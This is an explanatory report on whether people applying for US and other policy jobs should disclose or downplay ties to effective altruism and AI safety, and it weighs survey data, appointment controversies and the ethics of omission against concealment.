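# Whether to downplay effective altruism or AI safety ties when applying for policy jobs

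## The two communities and how their reputation changed

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. The AI safety community consists of people and organisations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The two communities share many members and funders, and both send people into policy jobs, meaning civil service posts, political appointments, and jobs in legislators' offices and think tanks. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder was EA's most famous donor, collapsed in November 2022. Since then, people in both communities have argued over whether ties to either one hurt applicants for these jobs and whether applicants should downplay them. Most of the argument took place on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board.

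EA began with charity. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Nolan and Forlini, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). Bednets and malaria medicine are the standard examples of what the money buys. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health still gets much more money than AI does (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, eNCA, 2026).

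The effective altruism movement took up AI through its "longtermists", who make protecting future generations from catastrophe a top priority and saw advanced AI as a plausible cause of one. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in this field, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million as early as 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and still pays for a good deal of the field's recruiting. Kairos, which builds training and talent programmes for AI safety, announced on the EA Forum that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years.

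By 2026, though, a newcomer could build a career in AI safety with little contact with EA. Abi Olvera attended an EA conference in 2017 while working as a diplomat, and later worked on AI policy. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), Olvera describes a field with its own pipelines for new people, many of whom join because they care about AI and its risks. Most of the people Olvera knows in the field work on narrow problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls, and many would rather avoid even the name "AI safety".

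An applicant can easily have ties to effective altruism (EA) without ties to AI safety, or the other way around. A doctor who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities has a tie to EA but none to AI safety. An engineer who took a course on AI risk and went on to study chip smuggling has a tie to AI safety but none to EA. However, Coefficient Giving may well have paid for the course, and an employer who notices the funder may not distinguish between the two.

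A tie here means any traceable link to either community, whether or not the person has ever called herself "an EA". For example, a 27-year-old applying to join the staff of a Senate committee might have several such ties. Her CV lists the university EA group she helped run and a Horizon fellowship, through which the Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in US government offices and think tanks. A funder's website shows the small grant that paid for her research on AI chips. She also has an EA Forum account under her own name, with a few comments from her student days, including one on shrimp welfare.

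An applicant decides what goes on her CV, but she has no say over a funder's list of grants. She also has little control over her old comments, because deleting them doesn't remove copies that others have made. In the Forum thread *EA Forum feature request more privacy features*, one commenter warned that a short program on an office computer could download much of the site in under five minutes.

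### A warning from before FTX

People were already worrying about such traces before the scandal. In *Consider Changing Your Forum Username to Your Real Name*, posted on 26 April 2022, Gruban (2022) encouraged Forum users to post under their full names and add their organisation, university, cause area and pledge to their profiles. Gruban's reasons were social, such as helping newcomers match a conference name tag to a comment they had read. But some commenters were thinking about policy careers. One judged the risk "very high for appointed jobs and real but lower for elected ones". This commenter argued that a politician filling a post can pick from a pool of a hundred and will look for any reason to turn someone down, whereas voters have to choose between two or a handful of candidates by election day.

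*Consider not changing your forum username to your real name* (2022) gave a longer answer that spring. It defines a *public EA* as someone whose involvement a stranger can establish in about one minute of Googling their full name, and a *private EA* as someone for whom about an hour of Googling turns up no connection. It acknowledges a grey area between the two. The definitions depend on what a search finds, not on conviction, so the committee applicant above is a public EA even if she lost interest in the movement years ago.

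The author then guessed at how a public tie to EA might become harmful. Few people object to clean water in East Africa, the author argued, but the public might well object to what surrounds EA: "billionaires, cryptocurrency, Silicon Valley, stuff like that". This could lead to a Twitter pile-on or hostile coverage in the mainstream press. The author expected most coverage to be neutral and thought the press less likely than Twitter to turn on EA, but much more harmful if it did. Anyone who needed to be an uncontroversial public figure, including policymakers, had the most to lose, and going public was hard to reverse.

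The post proved right about cryptocurrency within about half a year. Its ranking of the two dangers has also held up reasonably well, since newspapers and officials have hurt the label more than any Twitter mob has. But it was too optimistic in treating mostly negative coverage as improbable, since that came after FTX and again in 2026. It also doesn't mention AI, which would do at least as much as crypto to make the label political, or the possibility that the attacks might come from a government.

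Commenters disagreed with the author at the time. One had "never seen anyone get cancelled for being an EA" and doubted that any sane employer would fire somebody over a view about charity. Another expected EA to become unpopular in certain circles, where some people would be less willing to mentor its members or work with them. The second prediction is closer to how reputation usually affects hiring, where rejected candidates rarely learn the reason.

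### FTX and OpenAI

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had ties to EA that went well beyond donating. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), a hostile account by a writer who calls the movement a dangerous cult, traces them to a lunch with MacAskill in 2012. Bankman-Fried went into finance because of "earning to give", an EA argument for taking a high-paying job in order to donate more. By 2022 FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had committed more than $100 million in grants. MacAskill was one of its advisers, and AI safety was one of its main causes. The fund's staff resigned in the week of the collapse. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

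The best-known effective altruist in the world, Bankman-Fried, was a fraudster, and many people outside the movement thought of him first when they heard the label, though none of this implicated a student who had run a discussion group. People in Washington had another reason to remember him, because he had been among the largest donors to Democrats in the 2022 midterm elections and campaigns then had to decide what to do with his money. The association is also easy to revive. In November 2026, Jacob Davis's Jacobin article *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* attacked the movement for funding its own members. Its lead photograph showed Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm, pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against him at his trial. Manifund, an EA fundraising body, had just hired her as an administrator.

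EA's reputation suffered again, this time without a crime, when OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision had EA ties: Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and both women left the board. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in the company, publicly blamed the directors' devotion to EA, which he compared to a religion, and many commentators agreed.

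The evidence for that reading is thin. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. But the popular version was simpler and spread further. An employer who believed it would worry less about honesty, the concern FTX had raised, than about loyalty, and might wonder whether a recruit from this network would put its doctrine ahead of the institution. The story also led people who had never had reason to think about EA or AI safety to associate the two.

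### The attacks of September 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies, including Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development after AI agents hacked outside companies. President Trump rejected the idea and called the fear of AI a hoax. His officials criticised effective altruism by name. In the week of 14 September the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had earlier run the administration's AI policy, said EA-linked organisations were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that was pushing for regulation and would handicap the United States. Scribner collected all three remarks. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI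 meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

A memo then circulated in the White House in the week of 21 September, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Its author, a Trump political adviser who did not work in the White House, wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism, civil rights for digital minds and Bankman-Fried.

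For an applicant, the most instructive part of the memo may be how it treats people who had already distanced themselves from the label. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology, and her brother Dario had insisted in interviews that he was not a member. The memo named both anyway because of their connections, including Daniela's marriage to a former head of Open Philanthropy. A junior applicant is far less famous, so anyone is unlikely to map her friendships in the same way. Still, the adviser judged the Amodeis by their associations even though they had disclaimed the label.

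After the post and the memo, anyone publicly known as an EA who applied for a federal job, above all a political appointment, would be applying to an administration whose senior officials had denounced the movement by name. Neither document set a rule about hiring. The movement's politics make the problem worse. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of members leaned left, and they call EA a textbook political target for Trump.

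The label isn't safe with Democrats either. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, wrote in The Nation that the movement's excesses were far worse than the AI doomerism Trump complained of. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued in The New Republic that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced EA as a justification for hoarding wealth. One Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe "is crazy. And it's dangerous", though this donor had invested in an AI company and so had a stake in the fight over regulation. If a CV mentions EA, a Republican office might suspect that the applicant opposes the president, while a progressive office might suspect that they side with billionaires.

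The quarrel also drew coverage well beyond Washington. By 27 September, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color was running *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language explainer from the news agency EFE on what effective altruism is and why it clashes with Trump. The bad press was still continuing on 6 December, when the conservative site Townhall ran *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), a column attacking the movement, with keywords that included Bankman-Fried, fraud and Anthropic. Before 2022, an applicant could assume that most interviewers had never heard of effective altruism, but that assumption is much weaker now.

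### The movement's reply

EA's best-known figures responded publicly. Robinson told AFP, in the story that eNCA carried on 9 November, that the ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement could explain itself better. He saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up, and cited attendance at an October conference in New York as a sign of recovery from the years after FTX. He also rejected the attacks' premise that EA and AI safety are the same thing, though he said AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment.

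The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing on the duty to help distant strangers inspired the movement's founders, was more combative. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), he contrasted the charities that effective altruists fund, which expect to save more than 340,000 lives, with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also cited The Economist, which had put EA on its cover, for the finding that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. This finding is of limited use to a job applicant, because people who know the tenets are a select group and one suspicious person on a hiring panel can outweigh a friendly majority of the public.

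These replies came mostly from people whose careers already depend on being public EAs. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP that the movement benefited from having no leader or spokesperson, even if it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Olvera also wrote, on 8 October, that the movement is bigger than people realise and that much of it was not speaking up.

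## Evidence on whether the ties cost applicants jobs

Ties to effective altruism have probably kept some people from getting jobs in US AI policy, but nobody can say how many. The evidence is thin, consisting of a handful of personal accounts, one survey question from 2020, some opinion polls and one well-reported fight over an appointment. Public attacks on effective altruism don't show that any employer has rejected an applicant over it.

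### How a tie could cost someone a job

An applicant loses a job because of a tie only if the employer learns about it, infers something bad from it and hires someone else for that reason.

The Senate committee applicant lists her EA group on her CV, so the committee's staff would see it immediately. If she left it out, they might still find her Forum account through a web search, hear about her EA ties from a referee or see her funder in a news story. But many employers never look. In a Forum thread about whether to put EA on a résumé, one commenter expected most employers to notice only that the applicant had organised a charity-related student society. Another had searched for EA and found a BBC article about Bankman-Fried among the top results.

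Employers interpret the tie differently. A development economist wrote on the Forum that other development economists associate "EA" with caring about cost-effectiveness, while strangers in the San Francisco Bay Area would wrongly assume the economist thinks AI risk is a big deal. An interviewer in Washington might suspect extreme views or divided loyalty.

An interviewer with no objection to EA may still worry about the press. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser in the Biden White House, used a little-known law to bring in staff. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Some people called this a conflict of interest. Everyone in the story had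 got the job, and the article appeared almost four years after Matheny left the White House. But it shows a chief of staff that a recruit's funding history can attract press coverage long after the hiring decision.

The last step, whether the tie costs the applicant the job, is the hardest to observe. As one Forum commenter pointed out, legal risk makes employers reluctant to say why they reject people, so a dataset of reasons would be hard to build. An applicant can't learn much from her own results either. Suppose her EA tie cuts her chance at each job from 10% to 5%, a severe penalty that halves the number of offers she can expect. She would get ten rejections in a row about 60% of the time, compared with about 35% without the penalty, so such a run is only weak evidence that the penalty exists.

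An applicant might also lose out because of her EA work even if the employer has nothing against EA. A commenter writing from the hiring side said they would discount a title like "director" or "president" if the applicant and some friends had founded the organisation themselves. Many EA roles look like that on a CV.

### What people report

The broadest claim comes from Ozzie Gooen, a longtime EA researcher, who wrote in a 2024 quick take (a short Forum post) that he had heard multiple reports of people being refused AI policy jobs because of their history in EA. A reader asked how they knew this, and whether an employer had told them that EA was a PR risk or it was just something that "everyone knows" in US policy circles. People in the thread next discussed venture capitalists who attack EA in public, instead of answering the question.

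Gooen's claim is therefore second-hand at best, and "multiple reports" could mean five people's experiences or one story he heard from five sources. It is still some evidence, because he knows the community well and the reports concerned the kind of job where one would expect trouble. But applicants can't use it to judge how large the risk is.

Alix Pham, then a full-time organiser for EA Switzerland, wrote in 2024 that her affiliation was part of the reason she once didn't get hired. Her account is more credible because it worked against her own argument, in the same post, that people should be open about their EA ties. When a commenter pointed this out, she replied that it wasn't that simple and there was more to the story. She didn't identify the employer, explain how she knew or say whether it was a policy job.

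Pham's experience with events may be more informative than the lost job. Several people declined to speak at her events, or even to share them, for PR reasons, and this seemed to happen particularly in the policy world. One of them told her they would gladly take part if the event had a different brand, so they objected only to the name, not to Pham or the topic.

In the résumé thread, a student who ran a university EA group asked whether listing it would help or hurt with jobs outside EA. A commenter using a throwaway account answered that the student probably shouldn't list it for a US policy job, though this depended on the area of policy. Another user objected that the commenter gave no reasons and that readers couldn't check whether they worked in policy. The commenter replied that readers could take it or leave it. A real policy staffer would have good reason to hide their name, but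 they could have explained how listing the group hurts an applicant without revealing who they were.

Others in the thread told the student to list the group. One argued that for the vast majority of employers, running a charity-focused society shows character and energy. Another knew several EAs who played down their ties, often because they hoped to work in government, and thought this was probably a mistake because people generally see EA positively. In a separate discussion, a programmer recalled that six months of AI safety projects at the EA Hotel, a residence for EAs in Blackpool, had helped impress a consultancy, whose head later mentioned one of the projects on sales calls.

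Most of this disagreement comes from people having different jobs in mind. Involvement in a student group can help someone applying to a consultancy but hurt them when applying to a Republican senator's office. The optimists were mostly talking about employers in general, while the anonymous commenter was talking about US policy.

A retired member of the US military gave a similar warning about defence, commenting that it was generally inadvisable to claim the EA label among defence colleagues. It had also seemed inadvisable to mention military service among EAs. The comment describes a norm and doesn't report a rejection. But if people in defence already follow that norm, few applicants would have disclosed EA ties and few could have been rejected for them, so the scarcity of reported rejections is weaker evidence that disclosure is safe than it seems.

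### Surveys and polls

The only figures on what happened to EAs themselves come from the 2020 EA Survey. It asked respondents whether believing or acting on EA ideas had changed what people outside the community thought of them. The 994 answers divided as follows.

| Reputational consequences | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None at all | 441 | 44.4% |
| A mix of benefits and costs | 307 | 30.9% |
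| Mostly positive | 200 | 20.1% |
| Mostly negative | 46 | 4.6% |

Respondents with mostly good experiences outnumbered those with mostly bad ones by more than four to one. But a little over a third had at least some bad experiences, counting those who gave mixed answers.

These figures are weak evidence about policy jobs today. The survey predates the collapse of FTX, the OpenAI board fight and the Trump administration's attacks. It also covered every kind of work, so if fifty of the respondents had worked in policy and all fifty had suffered for their ties, their answers would have made up only 5% of the total. Its question was about reputation, which includes what one's friends and relatives think.

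Respondents also couldn't report opportunities that prejudice kept them from hearing about, as a Forum commenter pointed out. A member of the survey team replied that people often have a good sense of how others see them, especially overall, and that others are often quite explicit. That seems right about colleagues and acquaintances, but much less so about a stranger reading two hundred CVs. When the team member posted the figures in 2024, they hoped the next survey would show whether FTX had changed them, so no follow-up on that question had been published by then.

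Opinion polls are more recent but less directly related to hiring. *Pulse 2024*, a survey of 4,890 US adults by the research group Rethink Priorities, found that most people had never heard of EA. Among those who passed its stricter test of awareness, 51% felt positively about EA and 38% negatively. Among those who passed a looser test, the figures were 70% and 22%. When the survey described EA's core ideas to people who hadn't heard of it, 64% liked them and 9% didn't. Rethink Priorities ran a second wave with about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, still well before the administration's campaign.

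FTX's collapse also affected public opinion of EA less than many EAs feared. In one survey after the collapse, only 13 of the 233 respondents who had encountered EA brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a 2023 compilation of such polls, includes a guess that EAs who work in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's dramas.

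This may be true of outsiders in general, but people who hire for AI policy jobs are much more likely to know the term, and to know it from political news. Even the favourable polls suggest that an applicant could face an interviewer who dislikes EA. Suppose three people interview an applicant, all of them know what EA is, and their opinions match those of the stricter group in the 2024 poll. If their views are independent, there's about a 76% chance that at least one of them dislikes EA. Most people who dislike EA wouldn't veto a good candidate for that alone, but their dislike could decide a close contest.

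### Appointments where the ties became an issue

The best-documented case involves Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to a non-political post at the new US AI Safety Institute. They feared that his association with EA and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity.

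The report relied on at least two anonymous sources. EA Forum readers pointed out that it didn't say whether the sources worked at NIST or how many people were threatening to leave, which could have been just two. One source also complained that the department had rushed the hire through without telling anyone, so EA was not the only grievance. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for some of the work, including on chemical and biological threats, but sympathised with the scientists' apprehension.

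In the one case where reporters named EA ties as the objection, the candidate, Christiano, got the job. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists him as Head of AI Safety. But he was a prominent researcher, and the Commerce Secretary reportedly wanted him. If staff had raised the same objection to a junior analyst, the manager could have picked another candidate, and no newspaper would have covered it.

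The same institute changed directors twice in 2026, after the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither change is a documented case of someone losing a job over EA ties. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lasted four days as director in April. *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (International Business Times, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that the White House pushed him out because senior advisers, who hadn't known about the appointment, worried about his close association with an AI company. *Third AI leader out in a year* (Straight Arrow News) attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former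 Anthropic Researcher*). Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July without a public reason.

None of the reports on Burns mentions EA, though it might have affected how the advisers saw Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already accused the company of cloaking itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", in a statement reproduced in the Forum post *Department of War*. Burns's case does show that an appointment can be undone within days over one line on a CV if people with the power to block it find out late.

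### The comparison with political donations

Political donations are a useful comparison because both the tie and the screening are much easier to document. US law requires campaigns to disclose their donors, so anyone vetting an applicant can look up the applicant's donations. Reporters have also described the current administration's vetting. Fortune (2025) reported that top aides had roughly 4,000 political jobs to fill, wanted people who thoroughly supported Trump, and were pressing candidates on party loyalty more than past administrations had. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that officials planned to screen everyone who joined the administration, especially those who could shape policy.

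An AI safety supporter with a technical background consulted about seven policy people and wrote advice for political donors. It warns that giving to one party's candidates can make it hard to get certain jobs when the other party is in power, even if the donor gave only because the candidate cared about AI safety. The experts disagreed about how much this mattered, and for the same item, some reviewers thought the author's threshold was too high while others thought it was too low. The author knew of no case in which donations had hurt someone's ability to run an organisation that didn't work directly with the government.

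Even for donations to Democrats, the evidence consists of a known screening process and expert judgement, not a list of rejected applicants. No report describes similar screening for EA ties, such as a vetting form that asks about them or an official who searches for them. A donation to a Democrat is also direct evidence of partisanship, while an EA tie only hints at it because the movement's members lean left. Giving $500 to a Democratic congressional candidate may therefore hurt an applicant's chances more than her old comments on the EA Forum.

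The two risks can also combine. One commenter on the donations advice said that the same few hundred names keep appearing as donors to candidates with particular positions on AI, and that people in Washington already recognise the group, arguably not in a good way.

### How the risk differs between employers

The risk is probably highest for US political appointments. Loyalty is an explicit criterion, a single objection can end a candidacy, and the administration is openly hostile to EA. A publicly known EA would very likely face a penalty there, though no one has documented a rejection for that reason.

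Career civil servants traditionally have more protection, since the law is supposed to keep politics out of their hiring, but that protection has weakened. Axios' *Critics warn of loyalty test in new White House hiring guidelines* (2025) described four questions for civil service candidates, from janitors to economists, that critics saw as a test of loyalty to the president. *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists* (Vergano, 2026) reported that the White House stripped job protections from some federal scientists and other career staff in June 2026. The centre Burns briefly led, which is the agency that most obviously suits an AI safety specialist, has also moved closer to the president. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two former officials who said the centre had recently been asked to report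 informally to a White House office. An applicant for a job there should probably assume a risk closer to that of a political job than the civil service label suggests.

Congressional offices vary more, because each member or committee does its own hiring. The same tie might rule someone out in one office and go unnoticed in another. Horizon fellows have worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee with funding from Open Philanthropy, so the tie hasn't ruled out applicants everywhere. Press coverage of those placements has made the tie more visible, though.

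Think tanks probably vary even more. Some that work on AI policy, such as the RAND Corporation, have hosted Horizon fellows and would be unlikely to reject an applicant for sharing their funder. A think tank aligned with a party has reasons to screen for loyalty, much as an administration does, and one close to the Trump administration would now have reason to see EA as a political opponent.

Evidence from outside the United States is sparse and mixed. Someone from EA Netherlands wrote that friendly organisations had explicitly refused to associate with the group in public because of the EA brand, but thought the problem was worse in the US and among people who spend a lot of time online. The comparison with the US fits the fact that no other government has campaigned against EA in this way. However, the only first-hand account of a lost job comes from Pham, who was working in Switzerland.

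Almost none of this evidence separates EA ties from AI safety ties. The surveys asked only about EA. Gooen's reports concerned people with a history in EA who wanted AI policy jobs, and many of them presumably had both kinds of tie. The objections to Christiano named EA and longtermism, but critics of EA quoted in the same coverage disliked its focus on AI catastrophe, a focus that people with no EA ties can share. Burns lost his post over an AI company that officials associate with both communities. An engineer whose only tie is a course on AI risk can only guess, though reasonably, that she faces less suspicion than a former EA organiser, particularly if she now works on something concrete like chip smuggling.

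## Ways of handling disclosure, and where honesty sets the limit

An applicant who can't measure the risk still has to decide what to put on her CV and what to say if an interviewer asks. Her choices range from naming the tie to denying it. Every option except denial can be honest, though some become deceptive if she handles them badly.

### From open to hidden

The most open choice is to name the tie and explain it. The EA Switzerland organiser recommends this, even though her affiliation was part of the reason an employer once didn't hire her. Her best example is an AI governance organisation with Open Philanthropy funding, whose founders had never hidden their EA ties. She expected their contacts to trust them less after the OpenAI board fight, but the leaders told her that people outside EA had come to them for help understanding it. Openness protects applicants from being found out later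 and lets them explain the label before someone else does. But the organisation had years to earn its contacts' trust, and the story is its own account. An applicant has a page or two and perhaps a half-hour interview, and an office that shares the Defense Department's view of EA might reject her before the interview.

She can also name the influence or the work without using the label. One Forum commenter, who had changed their mind a few times, settled on saying "I have been influenced by effective altruism" without presenting as an EA, just as they don't call themselves a feminist or a consequentialist. An AI specialist can go further and talk only about chips or cybersecurity. This keeps the interview on what she can do, but it works less well when the work is also political. Scribner reported that the administration objects to AI safety thinking itself because it believes such thinking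 could let China overtake the United States, so replacing "effective altruism" with "AI safety" may gain her nothing in a Republican office. "Export controls on chips" would probably be better received, and it's also more accurate for someone who studied chip smuggling.

A student group is easy to describe by what it did, such as discussing and raising money for effective charities. The commenters who thought most employers would see only a charity society were in effect relying on this kind of description. But "charity society" is misleading if the members spent most evenings on AI risk, even if they also raised money for bednets. A referee may still use the group's real name.

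The anonymous commenter in the résumé thread advised leaving the tie off altogether when applying for US policy jobs. This is usually honest, because nobody expects a CV to list every student society. It helps most at the first screening, when a recruiter may spend a minute on each application. However, the applicant gives up a leadership credit, and the omission no longer protects her if the recruiter searches her name.

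Some people try to hide their online ties to EA. In 2022 the EA Forum's staff offered to hide users' profile pages from search engines on request, but warned that profile information can also be seen elsewhere. A commenter suggested replacing "e" with "3" in one's name, so that people could read it but Google would miss it. Another user removed their surname from their account. They thought this was worthwhile even for a 5% chance that EA's reputation would get worse and they would later want a non-EA job, though most readers could probably still work out who they were. Such measures hide the ties from a casual search but do little against a determined one, and an applicant who trusts them too much may be unprepared when the subject comes up.

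Nobody in the debate recommends the last option, falsely denying any ties. A lie protects the applicant only until someone checks, and interviewers who ask about EA have often already checked the applicant's background for it.

### Advice on writing online

Career advice conflicts on how visible to be online. Notes from a series of talks by about a dozen US policy professionals recommend keeping a low profile, because it preserves options, and being careful about anything that might slow a security clearance. But *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, advises people to write online about AI policy so that others in the field find them. ChinaTalk's *Policy*, an early-career guide, calls writing online "the most surefire way to get your first job in policy", since there are more candidates than jobs and good grades aren't enough.

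Most of the conflict between writing publicly and keeping a low profile goes away once the applicant considers what she'd write. An essay on chip exports under her own name is a work sample, but her student comment on shrimp welfare may be the first thing a hostile reader quotes. Someone answering questions about policy careers on the Forum added that "being known" in Washington can mean being known to a small group of people who will vouch for you. That kind of reputation leaves less to find online.

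The same advice explains why an AI safety tie is harder to drop than an EA tie. 80,000 Hours lists research, courses, fellowships and jobs at AI companies as the credentials that establish expertise in AI. An applicant who deletes her EA group loses one line about running meetings, but if she deletes her fellowship and research grant, she loses the evidence that she knows anything about AI and has to explain a gap of a year or more. She can change how she describes the work, but she has to keep the name of the fellowship.

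### One applicant, three CVs

The 27-year-old applying to the Senate committee has an EA student group, a Horizon fellowship and a research grant in her background. Every version of her CV lists the fellowship, perhaps as "Horizon fellow, semiconductor and AI policy", and the versions differ only in how they treat the student group.

| Approach | CV line | Answer if asked about EA | What a search adds |
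|---|---|---|---|
| Name the group | "President, Effective Altruism student group, 2019–20" | "I ran it in college because I liked checking whether charities work. Since then I've worked on chips." | The grant and her old Forum comments |
| Describe it | "President, student society on effective charity, 2019–20" | "That was the effective altruism group. I ran it for a year." | The same, plus the group's real name |
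| Leave it out | None | "Yes, I ran the student group. I left it off because people read a lot into the name." | The same, plus the fact that she ran a group at all |

Her answer to a direct question is essentially the same in all three cases, but they differ in how much she tells the committee's staff before they ask. The third answer may sound too frank, and she might prefer to say that she left the group off her CV because it was years ago. If she actually left it off because of its name, that would be a lie about her motives, and an unconvincing one if the CV lists her college rowing club from the same year.

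An employer could discover her ties through the fellowship whichever CV she sends. Its name mentions neither effective altruism nor AI safety, but a search for Horizon may turn up the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Reading that article before the interview would also help her prepare an answer. Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that the host office directs each fellow's work. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI. If she held a placement in Congress, she can say whom she worked for and what they asked her to do.

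I expect this applicant would gain little by describing the group instead of naming it, since a minute's search would reveal the connection. Someone whose EA ties are private has more to gain from leaving them out.

### When silence is honest

The best defence of omission is that everyone leaves some beliefs unstated. A commenter on the Forum argued in 2022 that silence about a belief isn't falsification, because a person who tried to announce everything she believed would never get any work done. The commenter had powerful supporters who would have hesitated to work together if they had learned of the EA tie at the first meeting. The commenter thought these supporters now knew them well enough to forgive the tie if they found out, partly because the commenter had never lied about it. This is a guess, since the supporters hadn't yet found out, but it fits how trust usually works.

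Omission can even give the listener a more accurate picture. The development economist doesn't mention EA to strangers in the Bay Area, because they would get the wrong idea, but doesn't hide it either. A reader of *EA adjacency as FTX trauma*, an essay discussed below, said that using the label with such people is like telling someone who has only ever heard of Mormons that you are a Christian. One commenter urged the economist to explain EA instead, since most relationships last long enough to correct a first impression. Another pointed out that job interviews and cover letters often don't give you that chance.

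Waiting to disclose also has option value, because a person can add her name to anonymous posts later if that becomes useful but can't reliably remove it once it's public. This is worth something when the future of the EA label is so uncertain. Waiting doesn't help someone who is already publicly known as an EA, though, and its value falls with time even for someone who isn't. After three years in an office, telling the boss about an old EA job may look like confessing to a secret.

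People on the other side accept that nobody has to announce the tie, but they object to active concealment. The Swiss organiser's examples were people who won't share an event with friends or appear in photographs from it. Such people are trying to make others believe there is no tie, which goes beyond leaving it out for lack of space. By this standard, removing one's surname from a Forum account is closer to concealment than omitting a student society from a CV, although a person can have good reasons for privacy unrelated to employers, such as avoiding a stalker.

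Critics of concealment also argue that being found out does an applicant more harm than disclosing, but that depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that an applicant who named the tie would lose 10% of the offers she'd otherwise get, and that an office that discovered an undisclosed tie would turn her down 25% of the time. She would then lose fewer offers by omitting the tie only if the chance of discovery was below 40%. That's plausible for an EA with little public presence, but much less so for someone whose Forum account appears on the first page of Google results. The 25% figure is doubtful because few recruiters would hold the omission of a student society against anyone. The extra penalty probably applies mainly to lies, or to omitting ties that mattered to the job.

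The most interesting objection concerns the employee's relationship with their employer. A Forum user wrote that they owe most people truthfulness, but owe full transparency only to allies. They noticed that some EAs seemed to treat their own government employers as competitors, and said, probably correctly, that this would change how those EAs approached their work. A chief of staff relies on an aide to brief a senator on AI bills, and has to answer when a reporter asks who paid for the aide's research. The aide can keep quiet about a discussion group from 2019 without harming anyone. If Coefficient Giving pays her salary now, or did last year, I think she should tell her boss before she works on a bill the funder cares about.

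### The charge against prominent people

*EA adjacency as FTX trauma* (2025), by a writer who signs as Matt, is about people who distance themselves from effective altruism instead of just not mentioning it. After FTX collapsed, many people who had been happy to call themselves EAs began calling themselves "EA adjacent". Matt's main examples come from the Wired article in which Daniela Amodei disclaimed the EA label. She also said there "I'm not the expert on effective altruism" and called it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee, said that she'd met effective altruists at the company but that EA wasn't a theme of the organisation. Amodei is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Askell used to be married to William MacAskill.

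Matt calls such answers "comically misleading", though in a footnote he stops short of calling them lies and accepts that the magazine may have quoted the two women unfairly. He thinks it's fine to leave the Forum, never mention EA again and discuss AI safety in other terms. The problem arises when somebody asks directly, because a person who knows enough to ask probably knows the answer. Matt thinks it would have been good enough to say, for example, that you were involved for several years and still sympathise with the core ideas but see your present work as distinct, or that you avoid ideological labels but know EA well and have colleagues who identify with it.

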